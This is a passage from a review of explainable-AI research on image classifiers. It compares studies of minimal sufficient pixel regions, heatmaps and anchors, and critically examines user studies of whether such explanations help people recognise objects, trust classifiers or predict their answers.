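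The table shows the accuracy of each new network. The first row gives the results of ordinary training for comparison.

| Pixels chosen by | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (full photographs) | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

New networks trained on random pixels reached only 50% to 54% accuracy. Carter and colleagues conclude that the chosen pixels contain real statistical patterns from the dataset, which a network can learn and apply to new photographs.

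But the table also shows that ResNet20 scored 94.9% on pixels chosen by ResNet18, higher than the 92.5% it scored on entire photographs, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Hiding 95% of a photograph can't add information about what is in it. The most likely explanation is that the choice of pixels revealed ResNet18's label, because the search had access to the whole test photograph and kept the pixels that supported that label. This would also explain why accuracy depends almost entirely on which network chose the pixels rather than on which one was trained on them.

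The positions of the pixels may be enough to reveal the label. Rong and colleagues trained a network on masks alone, and it could often predict the label. Their masks came from heatmaps, however, so the result may not apply to Carter and colleagues' pixels. Training a network on only the positions of those pixels would directly measure how well they predict the label.

The ImageNet results leave even more room for doubt. Here the search kept 10% of each photograph.

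| Network and pixels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original Inception v3, full photographs | 77.2% |
| Original Inception v3, chosen pixels | 73.9% |
| Original Inception v3, random pixels | 0.8% |
| New Inception v3, chosen pixels | 71.4% |
| New Inception v3, random pixels | 64.5% |

A network trained on images with blanks can do fairly well with almost any scattered tenth of a photograph, presumably because the dots still form a coarse version of the scene. When the researchers accepted the correct label anywhere in the network's top five, its accuracy was slightly higher on random pixels (85.4%) than on chosen ones (83.7%). The new network's success is therefore little help in explaining what was special about the chosen pixels. The original network's accuracy collapsed on random pixels, which shows how badly it handled blanks. Even on its own chosen pixels, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from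 76.1% to 45.1%.

The regions also failed to transfer between trained networks. One ResNet18 classified its own images, reduced to 5% of their pixels, with 94.8% accuracy. A second ResNet18, trained on the same photographs from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on those images, and the other two architectures did little better. Carter and colleagues infer that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns, any of which a network might learn to rely on. The failure to transfer is just as consistent with each network reacting in its own way to the blanked-out pixels.

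The new networks had learned something different from the originals. When tested on full photographs, the ResNets trained on chosen pixels got only 21% right, and VGG16 got 42%. Retraining shows that a classifier can work from these pixels, but not that the original network used them to classify the whole picture.

### Fifteen networks compared

If region size reflects how a network treats blanks, it should vary a great deal between networks. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) ran ReX, the search based on random rectangles, on 15 networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It set hidden pixels to zero and required only that the original label stay on top. These are five of the networks, with the average share of the picture that each one needed:

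| Network | All labelled photographs | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 Huge (first version) | 5.0% | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| EVA Giant | 5.4% | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| ViT Large | 9.9% | 9.8% | 11.1% |
| ResNet152-D | 13.4% | 13.0% | 15.5% |
| Inception v3 | 23.9% | 23.1% | 27.1% |

The paper gives two interpretations of the small regions that are hard to reconcile. The regions may indicate overfitting, since the largest networks classify images confidently from very little of the picture. They may also show that these networks handle unfamiliar input well, since recognising a seashell in a nearly blank picture requires this. On the second interpretation, Inception's large regions would mean that blank areas interfere with its classification.

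An experiment by Carter and colleagues counts against the second view. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with a random fifth of the pixels blanked out, which should have made the networks better at handling blanks and the regions smaller. Instead, the regions grew. ResNet18's accuracy on distorted photographs also rose from 75% to 80%, while its accuracy on ordinary ones fell by about one percentage point. Carter and colleagues suggest that the blanking disrupted the meaningless patterns. However, they used a different search and different photographs, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

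The networks' regions also lay in different places. The paper measures overlap as twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so identical regions score 1. The regions for EVA Giant and Inception v4 averaged 0.14. Their difference in size accounts for part of this low score, because a region covering 5.4% of the picture can score at most about 0.38 against one covering 23%, even if it lies entirely inside the larger one. The regions for the best ConvNeXt network and ViT Large were closer in size but still averaged only 0.30, which size can't explain. ReX reported only one region per photograph, so the region found for one network might also have been sufficient for the other.

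### Do mistakes come from smaller regions?

Carter and colleagues found smaller regions for misclassified photographs than for correctly classified ones. In the comparison of 15 networks, misclassified photographs had larger regions for every network, by an average of 2.6 percentage points of the picture after adjusting for differences between the networks.

| | Carter and colleagues | *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* |
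|---|---|---|
| Photographs | CIFAR-10 (10 labels), including distorted versions | ImageNet (1,000 labels), with a small check on Caltech-256 |
| What the region must achieve | A set probability, such as 99% | The label on top |
| Photographs included | Those that reach the set probability in full | All |
| Search | Hides one pixel at a time | Ranks pixels using rectangles, then adds them |
| Regions for mistakes | Smaller | Larger |

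The smaller regions for misclassified images are the more surprising result because the CIFAR-10 networks were less confident when they were wrong, and a less confident network should need more pixels to reach a set probability. Carter and colleagues therefore think mistakes tend to rest on especially flimsy patterns.

The criterion may explain some of the conflict. With 1,000 labels, a wrong label often scores only slightly above another. For example, one photograph that ImageNet labels "home theater" was classified as "television" by two ConvNeXt networks, a mistake that a person could easily make. A region may need extra pixels to keep "television" ahead of "home theater" when their scores are close. A 99% threshold excludes such photographs, because the network's confidence in the full picture is below 99%, and leaves only confident mistakes. This can't be the whole explanation, since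 Carter and colleagues found smaller regions at every threshold they tried. Running both searches on the same network and photographs, with each criterion in turn, would show which difference matters.

The ReX comparison suggests checking a new answer by comparing its region size with the sizes for earlier correct and incorrect answers. Because the findings conflict, a user would first have to establish whether larger or smaller regions suggest an error for a particular network, search and fill. The check would also be weak for a network like ConvNeXt-V2 Huge, whose average region sizes for correct and incorrect answers differ by only 1.3 points.

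### Nine per cent or twenty-four

Both studies tested Inception v3 on ImageNet, but the average region was unexpectedly larger for ReX (23.9%) than for Carter and colleagues (9.1%). Carter and colleagues required a score of at least 90%, and a label with more than half of the total score always ranks first. Every region that passed their test would therefore also pass the ReX test, so the smallest region that passes the ReX test can't be larger than the smallest that passes theirs.

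The choice of photographs could account for some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Carter and colleagues averaged over the 23,080 validation photographs, out of 50,000, that Inception v3 labelled with at least 90% confidence. If those averaged 9.1% and all 50,000 averaged 23.9%, the rest would have to average about 37%. That seems too high, because even the photographs that Inception v3 got wrong averaged only 27% in the ReX comparison. The two studies also used different copies of the network, which may have learned different weights.

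Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the search. The gradient search can assemble a region from pixels scattered anywhere in the picture. ReX looks for important pixels inside rectangles that already help to keep the label, so it may miss combinations of isolated dots. The region sizes that Kelly and Chockler measured also depended on which ranking was used to order the pixels. The regions differ in location too. ReX's regions almost always overlap the outline that people draw around the object, while those from the gradient search were often at the borders of the picture.

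A reported size is therefore only an upper limit on what the network needs, and a loose one if the search is poor. Using the same search for all 15 networks makes their comparison fairer, but a network that responds to scattered dots would still appear to need more of the picture than one that responds to a compact patch, because ReX is better at finding patches.

### Readable or faithful

Carter and colleagues use their results to criticise explanation methods that favour what people expect to see. If a network relies on meaningless pixels, they argue, a faithful explanation has to show those pixels, and a tidier picture would hide the fault. Kelly and Chockler, who helped develop ReX, say they don't mean to imply that their regions are easier to interpret than other explanations. The comparison of 15 networks mostly avoids the word "explanation", partly because many of the regions are so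 small.

The danger is real, but the argument rests on the disputed assumption that the network relies on the meaningless pixels when the rest of the photograph is visible. It also doesn't account for photographs that have many sufficient regions. If the network still gives the same label when shown only a dog's face, the face is sufficient, even if 51 scattered pixels would be too. Choosing the face because people can read it is misleading only if the caption claims that the network recognises dogs by their faces.

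A search can therefore be limited to readable shapes and still find sufficient regions, as with the smooth masks described earlier. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, went further and allowed only square patches. They enlarged each patch to fill the network's whole input, so there were no blanks, and trained a separate network for each of 16 patch sizes. For 3,492 of 5,000 small test photographs, trimming the patch's sides by two pixels at some size lowered the network's confidence by more than 0.5. An earlier experiment had found a similarly sharp drop in people's recognition when researchers made a barely recognisable patch 20% smaller. The smallest patches can still be ambiguous, since a wheel could belong to a car or a truck. Because the networks were trained on patches, the results can't explain the answer of an existing network trained on whole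 photographs.

How much readability matters depends on the user. Someone looking for faults can use an odd region to choose the next test. After seeing the plate in the pizza photograph, they could test the network on a plate of something else, without blanking out any of the image. A patient who wants to know why a classifier flagged a scan cannot use scattered dots. One could show both the smallest region of any shape and the smallest readable one, each with its score and fill. If the first covers 2% of the picture and the second 30%, the viewer can see how much area was added to make the region readable.

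Another approach is to change the network instead of the picture. Carter and colleagues averaged the outputs of five ResNet18 networks, which raised accuracy from 95.2% to 96.1% and produced larger regions than the individual networks did. Pixels that are sufficient for one network are rarely sufficient for the others, so the group needs more pixels. The researchers expect larger regions to mean more to people, because their four volunteers did better as more pixels became visible. However, they didn't test people on the group's regions, and a larger set of scattered pixels may be no easier to read.

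## What people learn from reduced images and heatmaps

A viewer who recognises what a reduced image shows may still learn little about the classifier. A viewer who sees only the beagle's muzzle, ear and collar on a grey background may recognise a beagle, come to trust the classifier, or predict how it will label the next photograph. User studies measure all three, sometimes under the same name, but one doesn't guarantee another. Someone could recognise the beagle from its muzzle, decide that the classifier is reliable, and then be surprised when it labels a cat with a red collar "beagle".

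### The pilot with 14 cut-outs

Schuessler and Weiß measured recognition and trust in a pilot study. They used two anchors for each of seven everyday objects, one made with LIME and one made from regions a volunteer had circled. Twenty researchers at their institute took part, and 15 returned the questionnaire.

In the first half, each participant saw one of the two anchors for each object, chosen at random. They named the object, rated how hard it was to name, and guessed whether a person or an algorithm had made the anchor. In the second half, they saw both anchors beside the original photograph and guessed again. They also rated how much they would trust the classifier with similar objects in the future, assuming that an algorithm had made the anchor.

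| | Correct label | Wrong label | LIME anchors | Human anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object identified | 75.64% | 18.52% | 62.75% | 59.25% |
| Difficulty (five-point scale) | 2.66 | 4.70 | 3.24 | 3.18 |
| Trust (five-point scale) | 3.89 | 2.17 | 2.99 | 3.83 |

People recognised objects about equally well from human anchors and LIME anchors. They could barely tell the two apart when they saw one at a time (57.45% correct, where guessing gives 50%), but did much better when they saw them side by side (82.52%). Some said that the human anchors followed the object's overall shape, while the LIME anchors picked out patterns within the object's parts.

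The large gap between correct and wrong labels is based on very little data. The percentages match 59 of 78 answers and 5 of 27, for a total of 105, which is how many answers 15 people would give if each were asked about seven objects. About half of the participants saw each anchor, so the 27 answers concern about four anchors. The objects in those photographs may also have been hard to recognise from any small region, since a person or a network had already mislabelled them.

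Some of the failures may have been successful explanations. Suppose the pilot included the regions circled by the volunteer who mistook a bottle opener for a key. A participant who answered "key" would have understood the volunteer's reason, but the answer would count as wrong because participants were scored on naming the real object. Schuessler and Weiß don't report what the wrong answers were.

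They conclude from the 75.64% that anchors usually reduce a photograph to its essential parts. Supporting this would require comparisons with random patches of the same size and with bare outlines, which the study lacks. Smoothing the edges by hand may also have made some shapes easier to recognise.

### Where the 79% comes from

In Schuessler and Weiß's study, the average trust rating was 28% higher for human-made anchors than for LIME's (3.83 against 2.99). Their abstract mistakenly gives the difference as 79%, which is how much higher the average was for correct labels than for wrong ones (3.89 against 2.17). The discussion section repeats the mistake, giving 3.89 and 2.17 as the averages for human and LIME anchors.

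The simple explanation for the larger gap is that, before collecting the trust ratings, the researchers marked the anchors that explained a wrong label. Someone who knows a classifier has just made a mistake has good reason to trust it less, whatever the anchor shows.

The smaller gap is harder to interpret, and the published averages don't establish what caused it. By the second half, participants could usually tell which anchors a person had made, so they may have trusted those more despite being told to assume that a machine had made them all. The wrong labels may also have been unevenly divided between human and LIME anchors. If all of the roughly four wrong labels had been on LIME anchors, the averages for correct and wrong labels would alone produce trust ratings of about 3.9 for human anchors and 2.9 for LIME's, close to the real figures. The recognition rates are evidence against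 such an uneven split, because it would probably have led people to recognise far fewer objects from LIME's anchors.

Schuessler and Weiß planned to repeat the study without a convenience sample and to separate these factors better. They also suggested paying participants according to how appropriately they relied on the system, instead of asking them about trust.

### Recognising the object

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues made a similar comparison with more kinds of photographs. They cut out regions selected in four ways: by where people looked while classifying a photograph, by what people marked by hand, and by the heatmaps of Grad-CAM and of XRAI, a method that scores connected regions. They then tested whether people and the ResNet that the heatmaps explained could classify the cut-outs.

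People found Grad-CAM's regions easy to interpret in indoor scenes and landscapes but not in photographs of objects, and the reverse was true of XRAI's regions. The pilot used only objects, so its near tie between LIME and human anchors may not hold for other pictures. People and the network largely agreed on which heatmap regions were easy to classify, but their performance diverged on regions chosen by people, so the network may not recognise a cut-out that people recognise easily.

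The regions people choose aren't always the ones that best help other people recognize an image. Müller and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people ranked pieces of a scene by importance. They put the main object first and neglected the surroundings. A second group saw the pieces one by one and needed fewer of them to identify the scene when the order came from a network's explanation than when it came from the human ranking.

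*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) compared four methods on reduced images of equal area. The paper's own method computes Shapley values for connected shapes in the photograph instead of superpixels. Each of the 43 participants saw 20 ImageNet photographs, reduced by one of the methods and shown beside that method's heatmap. For each photograph, they chose from four labels or "not sure". Afterwards they saw the full photograph with its label and picked the best of the four heatmaps.

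| Method | Object identified | Chosen as best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% | not given |

Prabhakaran and colleagues call the first task forward simulation, a term that normally means predicting a model's output. Their participants only identified the object, which they could do without knowing how the network would behave. The researchers also conclude that their method significantly improves identification, but the statistical test shows only that at least two of the four methods differ, and Grad-CAM scored highest. The identification rates are higher than the pilot's 76%, but choosing from four labels is much easier than naming an object unaided.

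Grad-CAM produced the best recognition but got the fewest votes of the three methods with reported figures. Participants were asked to prefer heatmaps that accurately marked the relevant pixels. They could not know which pixels were relevant to the network, so they presumably preferred the maps that best matched the object they could see.

*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a task in which 200 participants saw photographs containing at least two objects. Each photograph came with a heatmap made for one of the objects, and participants had to say which class the model was focusing on. Because the objects were all visible, recognising them was not enough, and participants needed the heatmap to answer. The task tests whether people can read the heatmap, but not whether they can predict the model's next answer.

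### Trusting the classifier

A useful explanation of a bad classifier should lower people's trust in it, so higher trust isn't always a good result. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) describes an early example in which the developers of LIME deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. People trusted the classifier less after seeing LIME's explanations. But the bias was obvious and the classifier had only two labels, so the result may not apply to subtler faults.

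Ratings of an explanation's quality have a similar weakness. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated heatmaps on trust and on "sufficiency", meaning whether the map gave them enough information to understand the model's decision. The sufficiency rating measures how well informed viewers feel, so a heatmap could get full marks even if its highlighted region is not sufficient on its own for the model to give the same label.

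In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) measured trust and prediction in the same people. They assigned 166 graduates in information and communication technology to Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants studied three photographs with their saliency maps. They then estimated how often ResNet-50 labels that class correctly and predicted which of six further photographs it would label correctly.

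| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the classifier (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy, percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |

Trust and satisfaction, measured by questionnaire, didn't differ significantly between the groups. But Grad-CAM users estimated the network's accuracy significantly better than both other groups, and made significantly better predictions about single photographs than LIME users. Guided Backpropagation, rather than Grad-CAM, did best on four of the seven automated measures, even though it produces almost the same maps when the network's weights are random.

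The study had no group without maps, so it can't show that any of the maps helped. ResNet-50 labels about 76% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly. If the test photographs were typical, a participant who always answered "correct" would have been wrong about 24% of the time, less often than the average participant in any group.

### Predicting answers from rules about words

The best-known evidence that anchors help people predict a model's answers comes from a 2018 study by Ribeiro and colleagues. In it, 26 students with some training in machine learning predicted the answers of several models, with and without explanations. Students could answer "I don't know", so the researchers recorded how many questions they answered and how many of those answers were right.

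Two of the tasks used tables of personal data, one about income and one about released prisoners. The other two used a system that answers written questions about a photograph. The photograph stayed the same throughout, and the explanations marked words in the question, so none of the tasks used image regions as explanations. In one example, the anchor for the answer "dog" was the word "What", because the system gave that answer to almost any question beginning with "What", including a nonsensical one about a toenail in a flowchart.

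The results for the two photographs were as follows:

| Explanation | Answers correct, photograph 1 | Questions answered, photograph 1 | Answers correct, photograph 2 | Questions answered, photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 39.8% | 68.4% | 30.8% |
| LIME | 57.5% | 71.5% | 76.3% | 54.2% |
| Anchor | 93.0% | 31.9% | 98.9% | 27.3% |

Anchors mainly taught people when not to make a prediction. Out of 100 questions about the first photograph, anchor users would have answered about 30 correctly and 2 wrongly, while LIME users would have answered about 41 correctly and 30 wrongly. Which is better depends on how serious a mistake is. Anchor users took about 5 seconds per prediction, compared with 9 for LIME users, and 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors.

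Results were less uniform on the tabular data. On the income data, people were right 100% of the time after one anchor and 68% after one LIME explanation. After a second explanation, anchor users were right 87% of the time and LIME users 90%.

These gains may not extend to image anchors, because the participants could apply the rules easily by checking whether a new question contained "What" or whether a new person was unmarried. The patches in an image anchor don't recur in other photographs, so the viewer has to decide whether a different ear in a different position is similar enough, and the anchor provides no guidance on this. The study did not test that judgement.

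### Predicting answers from heatmaps

A year after the pilot, Schuessler and Weiß followed their own suggestion about payment in a study with Alqaraawi and other colleagues. The researchers asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a VGG16 network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 new photographs, and paid them a bonus of 50 pence for each correct prediction. With each new photograph, participants saw 12 similar ones with the network's answers, several of which were wrong. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for these examples, but never for the new photograph.

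People who saw heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. The difference was just significant (p = 0.045), but it amounted to less than one extra correct prediction per 14 photographs. Showing the network's scores as well made no significant difference.

These percentages depend heavily on the choice of photographs. The network correctly found the animal in six, missed it in four and reported an animal that wasn't there in another four. The set contained no photographs in which it correctly reported no animal. Someone who always predicted that the network would report an animal would have been right on 10 of the 14, or 71%, which is higher than either group's average.

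Participants correctly predicted 79.4% of the network's correct detections, but only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses, which is worse than guessing. They expected the network to be right in 67% of cases, but it was right in only 43%. These figures are averages over all participants, with and without heatmaps. The study's conclusion gives higher figures for the errors, 49.2% for false alarms and 43.8% for misses, apparently for people with heatmaps. If so, people without them predicted only about 45% of the false alarms and 30% of the misses, and nearly all of the heatmaps' benefit came from photographs that the network got wrong. However, Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design doesn't support firm conclusions about each kind of outcome separately.

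The heatmaps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network used. Among people who saw heatmaps, 84% of the features listed were ones that a heatmap can highlight, such as legs or a tail, compared with 55% among people who didn't. Those who saw heatmaps also mentioned colour and background less often. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that heatmaps may draw attention away from properties of the whole picture, such as contrast or lighting, that also affect the network's answer. A reduced image could well make this worse, because it removes the background altogether.

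Irrelevant maps can make people worse at predicting a classifier's answers. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on explaining vision models, describes experiments with 1,150 people recruited online. In one, they learned to predict the answers of a classifier that told huskies from wolves using a biased set of photographs. They studied five examples and then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Half of the examples showed mistakes, so that people couldn't succeed just by naming the animal. One group saw explanations, another saw none, and a third saw maps of whatever stood out visually, made without the classifier. The third group predicted the classifier's answers less accurately than the group that saw no maps. A study that compares two explanations therefore needs a group that sees neither to show whether the better one helps people or only harms them less.

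The benefits of real explanations also vary between classifiers. According to Kares and colleagues, Grad-CAM improved prediction for one classifier but not for the others in related experiments that Colin and colleagues published in 2022. Kares and colleagues also cite HIVE, a 2022 study by Kim and colleagues in which people with Grad-CAM did better than chance. Kim and colleagues did not statistically compare different heatmap methods.

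A separate aim of explanations is to help people classify the photograph themselves. Müller and colleagues cite two studies, by Chu and colleagues (2020) and Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in which heatmaps did not improve people's accuracy. Whether the maps marked relevant or irrelevant areas made no apparent difference. Since the photographs were fully visible, people may have had little need for the maps.

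### Predicting answers from regions

The strongest result for regions comes from the experiment by Shitole and colleagues described earlier, which compared their graph of several regions with heatmaps. Students answered each question about partly hidden photographs first without an explanation and then with one. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that the graph raised accuracy from 57% to 86%, while heatmaps lowered it slightly, though not significantly.

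The graph also helped students judge when they were right. Students with heatmaps were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, whereas those with the graph were less confident when they were wrong. However, the graph took longer to use.

Of these studies, Shitole and colleagues' came closest to testing whether reduced images help people predict a classifier. One follow-up group saw only the regions at the top of the graph, which the researchers liken to anchors. These students scored lower than those who saw the full graph but worked faster. The researchers report comparisons with heatmaps for the full graph and for a version without its clickable display, but not for the top regions alone. The students who saw only the top regions still saw several at once, and all the questions were about the photograph the regions came from, so the experiment does not show what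 people can predict about a new photograph after seeing a single reduced image.

In *AtomEx* (2026), thirty people studied a vision transformer's scorecard with six solved examples, then predicted whether the model would answer yes or no to new photographs. Each coloured group of image parts earns points if it covers enough of the picture, and the model answers yes if the total reaches a threshold. For the beagle model, the red group is worth 5 points and the other four are worth 2 each, with 6 needed. Red plus any other group is enough, and so are any three of the others. Unlike a heatmap or a single reduced image, the scorecard showed participants both how much each group contributed and which combinations were sufficient.

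The researchers never told participants which category the model detected. Participants could still guess it from the examples, but they couldn't start by looking for a beagle and assume the model's answer would match. The same design would work for reduced images. One group could study six examples cut down to their sufficient regions, a second could see heatmaps of the same examples, and a third could see only the photographs and the model's answers.
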